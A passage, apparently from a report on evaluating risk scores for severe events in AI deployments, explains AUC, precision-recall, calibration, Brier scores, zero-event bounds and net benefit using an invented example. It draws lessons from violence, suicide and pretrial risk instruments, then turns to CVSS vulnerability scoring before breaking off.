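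The AUC of 0.80 describes pairs of deployments in which one had an event, whereas only one in 500 did in the population, so it does not mean the score is right 80% of the time. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula in which one minus the AUC is the share of uneventful deployments that outrank a deployment with an event, averaged over all the events. Here that is 20% of 9,980, so an average of 1,996 uneventful deployments rank above each one that had an event. Even with an AUC of 0.99, there would be about 100. A cut-off low enough to catch most of the events must therefore also flag a great many uneventful deployments.

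Real data show the same pattern. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (Minus, Coley and colleagues, 2025) used records of about three million mental health visits to predict self-harm in the next 90 days. In data with an event rate of 0.46%, one model had an AUC of 0.81. Flagging the visits above the 90th percentile of predicted risk caught 61% of the events, but only 2.2% of the flagged visits were followed by self-harm. Another model had an AUC of about 0.87 at event rates of both 0.46% and 1.84%, but the share of correct flags rose from 3.0% at the lower rate to 11.7% at the higher one.

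### How precisely 20 events measure the AUC

Hanley and McNeil also gave a formula for the standard error of an AUC. With $\theta$ for the AUC, $n_1$ for the number of deployments with an event and $n_0$ for the number without,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_1 - 1)(Q_1 - \theta^2) + (n_0 - 1)(Q_2 - \theta^2)}{n_1 n_0}}.$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random deployments with events both outrank one random uneventful deployment. $Q_2$ is the probability that one random deployment with an event outranks two random uneventful ones. Both depend on how the scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that $Q_1 = \theta/(2-\theta)$ and $Q_2 = 2\theta^2/(1+\theta)$ give slightly conservative standard errors for several plausible distributions. For an AUC of $\theta = 0.80$, $Q_1$ is 0.667 and $Q_2$ is 0.711.

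| Events | Uneventful deployments | Standard error | 95% interval for an AUC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,995 | 0.119 | 0.57 to the ceiling of 1 |
| 20 | 9,980 | 0.060 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.061 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| 100 | 49,900 | 0.027 | 0.75 to 0.85 |

Twenty events are too few to tell whether the score is mediocre or excellent. As with the earlier case-control sample, adding uneventful deployments to the first 200 hardly makes the estimate more precise. Halving its standard error takes about four times as many events.

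The 199,600 pairs reuse the same 20 events, so they are not independent. Hanley and McNeil compare an AUC's precision with that of an experiment that uses each case in only one pair. By that comparison, the 199,600 pairs estimate the AUC about as precisely as 45 independent pairs would, and the 49,975 pairs in the top row of the table about as precisely as 11.

The formula also fails in the top row, where it gives an upper limit of 1.03 even though an AUC cannot exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil advise against symmetric intervals when the expected number of misranked independent pairs is below five, and here it is about two. An interval calculated on the log-odds scale cannot exceed 1, and here it runs from about 0.48 to 0.95. With five events, an observed AUC of 0.80 is therefore compatible with a score that ranks no better than chance.

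Minus and colleagues used simulations to test whether rarity itself makes the AUC unreliable. They varied the sample size from 5,000 to a million and the event rate from 0.46% to 1.84%, and created 2,500 data sets for each combination. The AUC's errors depended on the number of events, not the event rate. An AUC estimated from 200 events in 100,000 deployments is therefore about as reliable as one estimated from 200 events in 10,000.

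Comparing two scores takes more events than measuring one. Hanley and McNeil calculate that if researchers test the scores on separate samples, each sample needs 176 cases with the event and 176 without to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90. Testing both scores on the same deployments takes fewer cases.

### The top of the list

A security team that can review 1,000 deployments wants to know how many of the events occur in the 1,000 highest-scoring deployments. The AUC doesn't measure this because it averages over the whole ranking. The next table adds more cut-offs to the invented example, with counts that keep the AUC at about 0.80.

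| Deployments flagged | Events caught | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 3 | 15% | 3.0% |
| Top 500 | 8 | 40% | 1.6% |
| Top 1,010 | 12 | 60% | 1.2% |
| Top 2,000 | 14 | 70% | 0.7% |
| Top 5,000 | 17 | 85% | 0.34% |
| All 10,000 | 20 | 100% | 0.2% |

A precision-recall curve plots precision (positive predictive value) against recall (sensitivity) as the cut-off falls. In the example, the top tenth of the scores contains 60% of the events, six times what a random selection of the same size would catch. This figure is easy to explain to a manager, but a checklist with few possible totals may not have an exact top tenth. The example flags 1,010 deployments instead of 1,000 because several tie at the cut-off.

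Researchers often summarise the precision-recall curve by the area under it (AUPRC) or by the closely related average precision, which is the mean of the precision values calculated at each event in the ranked list. If the events are evenly spaced between the cut-offs in the table, the average precision is about 0.017. A random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.002, the base rate.

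Some researchers prefer average precision, a summary of the precision-recall curve also reported as the area under it (AUPRC), for rare events. Ozenne, Subtil and Maucort-Boulch (2015), in *The precision-recall curve overcame the optimism of the receiver operating characteristic curve*, found AUCs above 0.9 but AUPRCs and positive predictive values below 0.2 when 1% of people had the disease. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) makes a similar case in political science, arguing that the ROC curve gives as much weight to predicting non-events as to predicting events. Average precision can also show an improvement that barely changes the AUC. *A Threshold-free Prospective Prediction Accuracy Measure for Censored Time to Event Data* (2016) compares two medical risk scores at an event rate of 1.3%. The score that used more information raised the AUC only from 0.79 to 0.82 but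 nearly doubled the average precision, from 0.039 to 0.077.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reject the claim that the AUC is misleading when events are rare, arguing that it measures ranking and was never meant to measure how often a flag is correct. They object to the AUPRC because it depends on the base rate. The same score would get a higher AUPRC at an organisation where 2% of deployments fail than at one where 0.2% do, so evaluators can't use the AUPRC to compare tests from different organisations.

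McDermott and colleagues show that the AUC and the AUPRC also respond differently to improvements in the ranking. Swapping a deployment that had an event with the uneventful one just above it raises the AUC by the same tiny amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the AUPRC more near the top. In the invented example, moving the highest-ranked event from 17th to 16th place raises average precision about 7,000 times as much as moving the eighteenth event from 5,833rd to 5,832nd.

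The choice should therefore depend on how the organisation will use the score. A team that can review only a hundred deployments has good reason to focus on the top of the list. But if missing an event is much worse than a false alarm, as it usually is for severe events, McDermott and colleagues argue that low-ranked mistakes deserve more attention, however rare the events are. Their argument would give priority to the disaster ranked 5,833rd.

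Choosing models by AUPRC can also neglect groups with lower event rates. In a simulation where 5% of one group and 1% of the other had the event, this mainly improved the ranking within the 5% group. Under the more realistic of two procedures, the AUC in the 1% group fell. Results on real data were mixed when the two groups' event rates were similar. If internal tools have a lower event rate than public-facing agents, a checklist chosen by AUPRC might rank the agents well and the tools badly. For a team that can review only a fixed number of systems, the share of events caught among those systems is a more direct measure of usefulness than AUPRC or AUC. AUC is the better choice for comparing results across organisations.

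### Predicted and observed risk

A total such as "13 of 18" isn't a probability, so it can't be well or badly calibrated. The builders have to attach a probability to each total or band and freeze it with the rest of the score. The next table shows three pairs of probabilities they might have attached to the example's flag. In the outcome data, 1.2% of flagged deployments and 0.09% of the others had an event.

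| Version | Predicted risk, flagged | Predicted risk, not flagged | Expected events | Observed-to-expected ratio | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 0.1% | 29.2 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.6% | 0.155% | 20.0 | 1.00 | 1.92 |
| C | 1.2% | 0.09% | 20.2 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The observed-to-expected ratio divides the number of events by the sum of the predicted probabilities. Version A predicts 1,010 × 2% + 8,990 × 0.1% = 29.2 events. Only 20 happened, so the ratio is 0.69 and the predictions are too high overall. Van Calster and colleagues describe a real model with the opposite error, which estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC in 894 women was very good, at 0.91, but its ratio was 1.23, meaning there were 23% more cancers than it predicted.

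The calibration intercept expresses the same kind of error in log-odds. Evaluators find the number $a$ that makes the predicted total correct in

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + \ln\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the predicted risk and $p$ the corrected one. An intercept of 0 means no correction. For Version A, $a$ is −0.38, which multiplies every deployment's odds by 0.68.

The calibration slope measures whether predictions are too far apart or too close together. Evaluators estimate it by fitting a second equation that also multiplies the predicted log-odds by a number $b$, the slope. Version A gives flagged deployments 20.4 times the odds of the others, but the observed odds ratio is 13.5. Its slope is 0.86, and raising the predicted odds ratio to that power gives the observed one ($20.4^{0.86}$ is about 13.5). Fitting too many weights to too few events typically produces slopes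 below 1.

Evaluators need both kinds of measure because errors can cancel out. Version B has a perfect observed-to-expected ratio, but its slope is 1.92 because flagged deployments failed twice as often as predicted and unflagged ones only a little over half as often.

A calibration curve plots observed against predicted risk across the whole range, either in groups or as a smoothed line. Van Calster and colleagues consider this graph, with confidence intervals, the most important check, but the example has too few events for it. If the evaluators divided the deployments by score into ten groups of about 1,000, the top group would contain about 12 events and the next about two. The other eight groups would share six events, so at least two groups would have none, and the lower end of the curve would mostly reflect chance.

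Even the flagged group's risk is uncertain. With 12 events in 1,010 deployments, the observed risk is 1.2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 2.1%. Version A's prediction of 2% is well above the observed risk but within the interval, so the evaluators can't rule it out. Version A's overall ratio of 0.69 has an interval of about 0.42 to 1.06, which includes 1, the value for perfect calibration.

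All three versions have the same AUC because they put the deployments in the same order. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from the ovarian cancer model by 100 would not change the AUC, but doctors would then advise even women at extremely high risk against the more extensive operation. Changing the overall level of risk also barely changes the AUC. In a calculation with 200,000 loans, *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) multiplied every loan's odds of the event by about 5.6, and the best attainable AUC changed by only 0.0034.

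After the study, the builders could recalibrate Version A by replacing its probabilities with Version C's. They would then have to test the corrected version on new outcomes. Recalibration would make the stated risks more accurate but would not improve the flags, which would still be wrong almost 99% of the time. Pollanen proves that any adjustment that keeps the order of the scores also keeps the likelihood ratio at each corresponding cut-off.

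*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, reports that calibration is the measure most often missing from studies of machine-learning predictions in medicine. A developer who publishes only an AUC for an AI risk score has given no evidence that events assigned a 2% risk happen about 2% of the time.

### Why a low Brier score means little here

The Brier score combines discrimination and calibration in one number. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for an event and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. Suppose someone ignores the checklist and predicts a risk of 0.2% for every deployment. The Brier score is

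$$\frac{20 \times (1 - 0.002)^2 + 9{,}980 \times (0 - 0.002)^2}{10{,}000} = 0.001996.$$

If 0.2% of deployments fail, predicting a 0.2% chance of failure for every deployment gets a Brier score of 0.001996, where lower is better. Predicting 0% for every deployment gets 0.002, and predicting 50% gets 0.25. The constant 0.2% prediction scores well even though it can't distinguish riskier deployments from safer ones, which is why its AUC is only 0.5.

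The checklist improves only slightly on the constant prediction. With Version C's probabilities, its Brier score is 0.001985. The scaled Brier score, which is 0 for the constant prediction and 1 for a perfect one, is about 0.006, even though the flagged deployments are 13 times as likely to fail as the others. In the study by Minus and colleagues, three models had Brier scores of 0.004, to three decimal places, at the lowest event rate, while their AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.87.

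The Brier score is still a fair way to compare two sets of predictions for the same deployments, because stating probabilities other than the true ones cannot improve the expected score. A developer who reports it should also report the score of the constant prediction.

### When nothing has happened yet

Most organisations will have no severe events to analyse, and the usual approximate formulas for a confidence interval fail in that case (*Safety evaluation and confidence intervals*, 1997). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a simple substitute to surgeons who report operations without complications. After $n$ cases with no events, the upper limit of the 95% interval is about $3/n$. If a company has run AI systems for 300 deployment-years without a severe event, the upper limit is about one event per 100 deployment-years,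 so the company can't conclude from this record alone that the risk is negligible.

This "rule of three" comes from asking how high the risk could be before a clean record became surprising. If each deployment-year has a risk $p$, the probability of no events in $n$ independent deployment-years is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

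| Deployment-years without an event | Upper limit for the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

After 300 deployment-years without a severe event, a yearly risk of 1% is still plausible, which is five times the base rate of 0.2% in the invented example. The company would need 1,500 deployment-years without an event to bring the upper limit down to that base rate.

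The rule requires independent observations, but AI deployments often share a model, so one fault can affect many of them. Suppose the 300 deployment-years come from three models with 100 deployments each, and the outcomes of deployments that share a model have a correlation of only 0.05. A standard correction divides the number of observations by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6. That leaves the equivalent of 50 independent deployment-years and an upper limit of about 6%.

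The same problem affects every interval in this section. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) tested intervals for a model's accuracy in simulated data with clusters of related cases. When the cases in a cluster were strongly correlated, intervals that treated them as independent contained the true accuracy 27% of the time, compared with 92% for intervals that allowed for the clusters. Evaluators should therefore record which model each deployment runs on and treat deployments of the same model as a cluster when they calculate uncertainty.

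An upper limit is also a poor estimate of the risk. If the company multiplied an upper limit of 1% by a loss of $1 million, it might spend up to $10,000 a year on protecting each deployment. If the true risk were 0.2%, only $2,000 would be justified. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that cautious limits can cause errors like this when people use them in later calculations. They recommend combining the data with a prior distribution that represents what people already know.

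For example, a prior equivalent to one event in 500 earlier deployment-years, combined with 300 deployment-years without an event, gives an estimate of 1 in 800, or 0.125%. But nobody has good figures for the earlier experience with AI. Priors meant to express ignorance do not solve this problem, because they give different estimates, with two common ones giving 0.33% and 0.17% after the same 300 deployment-years. Until there are better data, a company would do well to show its decision under several priors, along with the upper limit.

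### Whether acting on the score is worthwhile

A good AUC and good calibration do not show that an organisation should act on a score. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced net benefit in 2006 to evaluate predictions by the decisions they lead to. To calculate it, the user first chooses a threshold probability $t$, the lowest risk at which a precaution is worth taking. If a severe event costs $1 million and a $10,000 precaution always prevents it, the threshold is 1%.

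Users can also calculate the threshold by comparing the harm of a missed event with that of a false alarm. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary procedure, so the threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. For the $10,000 precaution, missing an event forgoes a net saving of $990,000, which is 99 times the cost of a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/(99 + 1), or 1%.

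With $TP$ for the number of correct flags, $FP$ for false flags and $n$ for all deployments,

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

At a threshold of 1%, the example score has a net benefit of 12/10,000 − 998/10,000 × 1/99 = 0.00019. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of 0, so the score is slightly better. Over 10,000 deployments, the gain is equivalent to preventing 1.9 severe events at no cost. In dollars, the gain is $1.9 million, because precautions for the 1,010 flagged deployments cost $10.1 million and prevent 12 events that would have cost $12 million in total.

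At a threshold of 2%, where each precaution costs $20,000, the net benefit is −0.00084. The precautions now cost $20.2 million in total and still save only $12 million, so the organisation would do better to flag nothing.

| Threshold | Cost of the precaution | Net benefit of the score, in events per 10,000 deployments | Net benefit of flagging everything | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $500 | 11.5 | 15.0 | Flag everything |
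| 0.5% | $5,000 | 7.0 | −30.2 | Use the score |
| 1% | $10,000 | 1.9 | −80.8 | Use the score |
| 2% | $20,000 | −8.4 | −183.7 | Flag nothing |

A decision curve plots these figures across a range of thresholds. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (2019), Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg suggest labelling its axes "benefit" and "preference", because the threshold expresses how the user weighs the two mistakes. People can reasonably disagree about the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians' thresholds for the more extensive ovarian operation ranged from 5% to 40%.

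The result at 2% applies only to this cut-off, not to the whole score. If the organisation flagged only the top 100 deployments, it would catch 3 events with 97 false alarms, and the net benefit at 2% would be positive, at about 1.0 event per 10,000 deployments. But that estimate depends on only three events, and the 95% interval for the risk in the top 100 runs from 0.6% to 8.5%.

Bad calibration can make a score harmful even if its ranking is good. An organisation that believed Version A's prediction of 2% would take the $20,000 precaution for all 1,010 flagged deployments and lose $8.2 million compared with doing nothing. An AUC can't show this because it measures only ranking. *Decision curve analysis* describes a comparison of two prostate cancer models in which the one with the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated. Net benefit can help a doctor choose between such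 models because it accounts for both ranking and calibration.

Evaluators who collected only a sample of the uneventful deployments must weight those deployments before calculating net benefit. In the earlier sample of 20 deployments with events and 200 without, the score correctly flagged 12 deployments and falsely flagged 20. At a threshold of 1%, the unweighted formula gives a net benefit of 0.054, about 280 times too high. Each sampled uneventful deployment represents 49.9 in the population, so the 20 false flags become 998, and the correct net benefit is again 0.00019.

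Statisticians disagree about whether to report confidence intervals for net benefit, but the uncertainty matters here. The score's net benefit is positive only if the flagged group's true risk is above the threshold, and the interval for that risk, 0.6% to 2.1%, includes both the 1% and 2% thresholds. The organisation can still use the best estimate if it has to decide now, but 20 events are too few to establish that acting on the flags is worthwhile at a 1% threshold or wasteful at 2%.

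## What scores for violence and suicide have achieved

Psychologists and psychiatrists have used structured instruments to assess the risk of violence since the late 1980s. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) counts more than 400 instruments for violence and offending. Researchers have followed people for years after they were scored to see who became violent, and others have done the same for suicide, which is much rarer. Their results give a realistic idea of how well a carefully built score can predict a serious event.

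### How two instruments reach a rating

The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) is an actuarial score with 12 items. Its builders followed 618 men from a secure psychiatric hospital in Ontario, 31% of whom were violent again within about seven years. For each answer to an item, they added one point for every five percentage points by which the rate among men with that answer exceeded 31%, and subtracted one for every five points below.

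A man who failed on an earlier conditional release gets 3 points, for example, which corresponds to a violent reoffending rate of about 46%. A man whose victim died loses 2 points, while one whose victim had slight injuries or none gains 2, because the men who had killed were less likely to be violent again. A committee of experts would probably have chosen the opposite weights. The assessor adds up the 12 numbers, and a total of 14 or more counts as high risk.

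The HCR-20 uses structured professional judgment. Ten of its 20 items cover the person's history, five cover their current mental state and five cover the circumstances they are likely to face. In version 2, which most of the studies used, the assessor scores each item 0, 1 or 2 and then decides, without using a formula, whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high.

### Results from 73 samples

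Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, combined results for nine instruments, including the VRAG, the HCR-20 and the Static-99, a ten-item score for sexual offenders. Their 73 samples contained 24,847 people in 13 countries, and 23.7% of them offended during follow-ups that averaged about four years. Fazel and colleagues excluded studies that developers had used to calibrate actuarial tools, since those can exaggerate accuracy. In the table, "flagged" means that the tool rated a person as moderate or high risk.

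| | Violence | Sexual offences | Any crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 30 | 20 | 23 |
| Median base rate | 32% | 17% | 28% |
| Median AUC | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 88% | 41% |
| Specificity | 36% | 34% | 80% |
| Median positive predictive value | 41% | 23% | 52% |
| Median negative predictive value | 91% | 93% | 76% |

The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who did not offend. For violence, this means an institution could release about ten people rated "low" for each one who became violent.

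The tools for general crime had the lowest AUC but the highest positive predictive value. They flagged far fewer people, and crime of any kind was more common than sexual offending. This is another reason not to compare tools by positive predictive value alone.

A moderate or high rating for violence was weak evidence. It multiplied the odds of violence by only about 1.4 (0.92/0.64), which raises a 32% risk to 40%. A low rating was more informative and reduced the risk to about 9%. Fazel and colleagues therefore suggest using the tools to screen out low-risk people. They conclude that the evidence doesn't support using them alone to decide on detention, sentencing or release.

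Screening out low-risk cases is much less useful when events are rare. With the same sensitivity and specificity, a score would flag about 6,400 of the 10,000 invented AI deployments, including 18 of the 20 that had severe events. Its "low" ratings would be correct 99.96% of the time, compared with 99.8% if every deployment were rated low-risk.

The results also depend on how researchers treat the middle category. When Fazel and colleagues left out everyone with a moderate rating, the odds ratio for violence rose from 6.1 to 16.8. A developer could make an AI risk score look better in the same way, by comparing only the deployments rated "critical" with those rated "low".

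The 2023 review by Ogonah and colleagues covers 50 studies of people discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals. In external validations with more than 100 patients, the pooled AUC for violent reoffending was 0.69 for both the HCR-20 and the VRAG, and 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.73) for the Static-99. The two reviews cover different populations, so the slightly lower figures aren't evidence that the tools have become worse, but they show no improvement either.

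The quality of the research is a bigger concern. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias, largely because of how researchers analysed the data. Only one study reported calibration. Forty-seven used new offences or recidivism as the outcome, so they would have missed most unreported violence.

### Formula or judgment

Neither review found a clear difference in accuracy between actuarial tools and structured judgment. Fazel and colleagues tested whether the type of instrument explained differences in accuracy and found no evidence that it did, although some earlier reviews had favoured actuarial tools. In the later review, the VRAG and the HCR-20 had the same pooled AUC.

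This does not show that the two methods are equally good. Only nine of the 30 violence samples used an actuarial tool, always the VRAG, and Fazel and colleagues mostly compared tools across different groups of people, so they could easily have missed a modest difference. The VRAG and the HCR-20 also overlap, since both include a score from the same psychopathy checklist.

The results give no general reason to forbid reviewers from departing from the total, as the reviewer does when she rates the refund agent "high" at only 9 points because someone stole the retailer's order database. But they also don't show that such departures help, so an organisation that allows them should record both the total and the final rating and test each against later events.

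### Suicide attempts and suicide deaths

Early results for suicide were less promising. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies from fifty years of research. Individual risk factors, such as depression or an earlier attempt, predicted suicide attempts and deaths only slightly better than chance, with AUCs below 0.6. But most of the studies examined factors one at a time, so the result is weak evidence of how well a score that combines many of them would predict.

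Models that combine many facts from health records do much better. A substantial share of people who die by suicide see a health service in the year before, which gives a hospital both data and a chance to help (Kessler, Bossarte and colleagues, 2019, *Suicide prediction models*). *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* developed such models on 65% of visits and tested them on the other 35%. The table shows outcomes in the 90 days after visits to mental health specialists, with the top 5% of scores flagged. The counts per 100,000 visits are calculated from the published percentages.

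| | Attempts | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.851 | 0.861 |
| Events per 100,000 visits | about 620 | about 27 |
| Events after the 5,000 flagged visits | 270 | 13 |
| Sensitivity | 43.7% | 48.1% |
| Specificity | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 5.4% | 0.26% |

The models ranked suicide deaths at least as well as suicide attempts, and a flag multiplied the odds of either by more than nine. But deaths were about 23 times rarer, so a flagged visit was about 21 times less likely to be followed by a death than by an attempt. The invented base rate of 0.2% for AI falls between the rates of the two outcomes. Raising the cut-off helps only a little. Among the 1% of visits with the highest scores, 0.62% were followed by a suicide death, and more than three-quarters of the deaths followed other visits.

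In *Prediction models for suicide attempts and deaths*, Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019) found that most models had a positive predictive value of about 1% or less for suicide death, according to *Suicide Prediction Modeling*, a summary by the Suicide Prevention Resource Center. Belsher and colleagues also simulated the use of such models and got a very large number of false positives. They concluded that the models had limited practical ability to predict attempts and deaths.

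Some studies report much higher figures. *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* gives a pooled positive predictive value of 5.5% for suicide across risk scales. In *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment, Patient Self-report*, models found two-thirds of the attempts in the following month, and about 30% of their flags were correct. That was only slightly more than twice the rate of attempts in the whole sample, where attempts were very common. When the outpatient model flagged a quarter of visits, it caught 79% of attempts. Only 2% of its flags were correct, but that was more than three times the average risk. The outpatient model was better than these models at finding the people most at risk, even though a much larger share of its flags were wrong.

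More elaborate models have added little. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* compared a simpler model for predicting suicide attempts with a combination of three models that used detailed patient histories. The combination raised the AUC from 0.846 to 0.858. In the 1% of visits with the highest risk scores, it raised the share of correct flags from 10.4% to 11.1%. A hospital with many patients might still find this gain worthwhile.

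### When a wrong flag costs a phone call

As with the refund agent, whether a 2% or 5% chance is too low to act on depends on what is done in response to a flag. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* defends the models on these grounds. It describes an economic analysis that calculated how often flags in US primary care would have to be correct for the help that follows to be worth its cost, assuming a specificity of 95%.

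| Help for each flagged patient | Needed for attempts | Needed for deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and telephone calls | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The outpatient study's primary care model for suicide attempts would pass both tests. At almost exactly that specificity, 2.5% of the visits it flagged were followed by an attempt within 90 days. Offering help after every flagged visit could still be worthwhile.

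The thresholds come from an economic model, not from a trial in which flagged patients did better. They depend on how well the help works. Staff who make 39 unnecessary calls for every useful one may also stop taking the flags seriously, a danger the same article acknowledges as "alarm fatigue". The argument also fails if the response does serious harm. Most patients can ignore an unwanted phone call, but a person held unnecessarily in a locked ward for a month loses their freedom and perhaps their job.

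### Judges in Dane County

Researchers have also tested whether the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor score that US courts use before trial, improves decisions. Its builders had data on about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. That is far more data than any AI score has had. A review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including this one.

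Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial for two and a half years. Half of the eligible defendants received an assessment at their first court appearance (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The judge had to choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. The score came with a recommendation for one or the other.

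In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Recommendation was cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

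The judge followed the recommendation somewhat more often after seeing it, but set cash bail about as often as before. To find out whether the decisions had improved, the researchers had to count two kinds of error. The first, which they could observe, is releasing someone without bail who then misses court or commits a crime. The second is setting bail for someone who would have done neither without it, and nobody can observe what that person would have done.

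Randomisation avoids the problem because both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Suppose that share is 70 in every 100 defendants. If the judge gives signature bonds to 55 of the 70 without the score and to 58 with it, the score has prevented three unnecessary bail decisions, even though nobody can tell which three. The calculation uses only the difference between 55 and 58, so it doesn't require knowing the share.

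Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in either kind of error or in the two combined. They also estimated that following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions. This result partly reflects the county's policy, because a separate formula turns the risk scores into a recommendation based on local resources and how much misconduct the county will tolerate. A more lenient formula could have recommended bail less often using the same scores.

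The final results were similar. The *Abbreviated Dane County A2JLab PSA DMF Summary Report*, by Danser, Greiner and colleagues, reports modest shifts towards the recommendations but no corresponding change in new crime, violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

The trial could have missed a small benefit, especially for violence. Only about 5% of the defendants in the interim data had a new violent offence. With about 945 people in each group, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5%, and a much smaller chance of detecting a fall to 4%. The trial also tested only one tool in one county.

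Other evidence is more favourable but less reliable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which the use of risk tools was associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. In a simulation based on real bail cases, replacing the judges with an algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7%. In practice, however, judges only receive advice, and a study of sentencing in Virginia found that the advice influenced them less over time.

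### How far the results apply to AI systems

Based on results from the violence tools, a carefully built checklist can probably reach an AUC of about 0.7. Results from the suicide models suggest that detailed records can raise this to about 0.85. Both figures may be optimistic for AI, because deployments are in some ways harder to study than people.

Researchers have many people to study. Even the 5,879 offenders in Fazel and colleagues' review are almost 300 times as many cases as the 20 severe events in the invented example. People are also mostly independent cases, since one patient's relapse rarely causes another's, whereas thousands of deployments may share a model and its faults. People change slowly too, so an offence from ten years ago can still help predict a man's risk today. The ten historical items of the HCR-20 had a pooled AUC of 0.72 on their own, at least as high as the full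 instrument's. A new AI deployment has no such history, and an update to its model can make last year's record a poor guide to its current risk.

Some of the weaknesses in this research are unrelated to its human subjects. AI researchers could avoid these from the start by publishing calibration along with the AUC, reporting results for every risk band, and looking for events missing from official records.

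AI researchers would also find some experiments easier to run, because an organisation can hide the score from half of its review teams without affecting anyone's liberty. A trial that used severe events as the outcome would still have to be very large. At a base rate of 0.2%, an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the risk requires about 23,500 deployments in each group. A much smaller trial could compare the teams' decisions, for example by testing whether teams that see the score find more serious faults in the same number of hours.

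## What scores for software flaws and cyber insurance have achieved

Companies find flaws in their software faster than they can fix them. The median company fixes 15.5% of its open flaws in a month, according to research cited in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023). Security teams therefore score flaws to decide which to fix first, much as the retailer might score its AI systems. Attackers use thousands of flaws every month, so researchers can test these scores against far more outcomes than any study of violence or suicide could. Cyber insurance allows a second comparison, between companies' answers to questions about their security and the claims some of them later make.

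### Eight questions about a flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the starting point for AIVSS, rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains it. In version 3.1, an assessor answers eight questions, and a formula converts the answers to a score.

| Question | Answers and their values |
|---|---|
| Where must the attacker be? ($V$) | Anywhere on a network 0.85; on a nearby network 0.62; on the machine 0.55; in physical contact 0.20 |
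| How difficult is the attack? ($D$) | Easy 0.77; difficult 0.44 |
| What access rights does the attacker need? ($P$) | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
| Must a victim do something? ($U$) | No 0.85; yes 0.62 |
| How much confidentiality ($C$), integrity ($I$) and availability ($A$) is lost? (three questions) | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |
| Does the damage spread beyond the flawed component? | If yes, the formula changes |

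For a harmful flaw whose damage does not spread, the score is

$$6.42\,[1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)] + 8.22 \times V \times D \times P \times U,$$

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. Suppose a malicious web page can take over the computer of anyone who visits it. The attack is easy and needs no access rights, but a victim has to open the page. The formula gives 5.87 + 2.84, which rounds up to 8.8, or "High".

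The formula does not include whether anyone is attacking the flaw or how many computers have it. FIRST states that CVSS measures severity and warns against using it to measure risk, but organisations often do so anyway. A US government protocol told them to use CVSS scores to help decide which flaws to fix first. A company that fixes everything scoring 7 or more first is acting as if those flaws were the most likely to harm it.

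### Two assessors, one flaw

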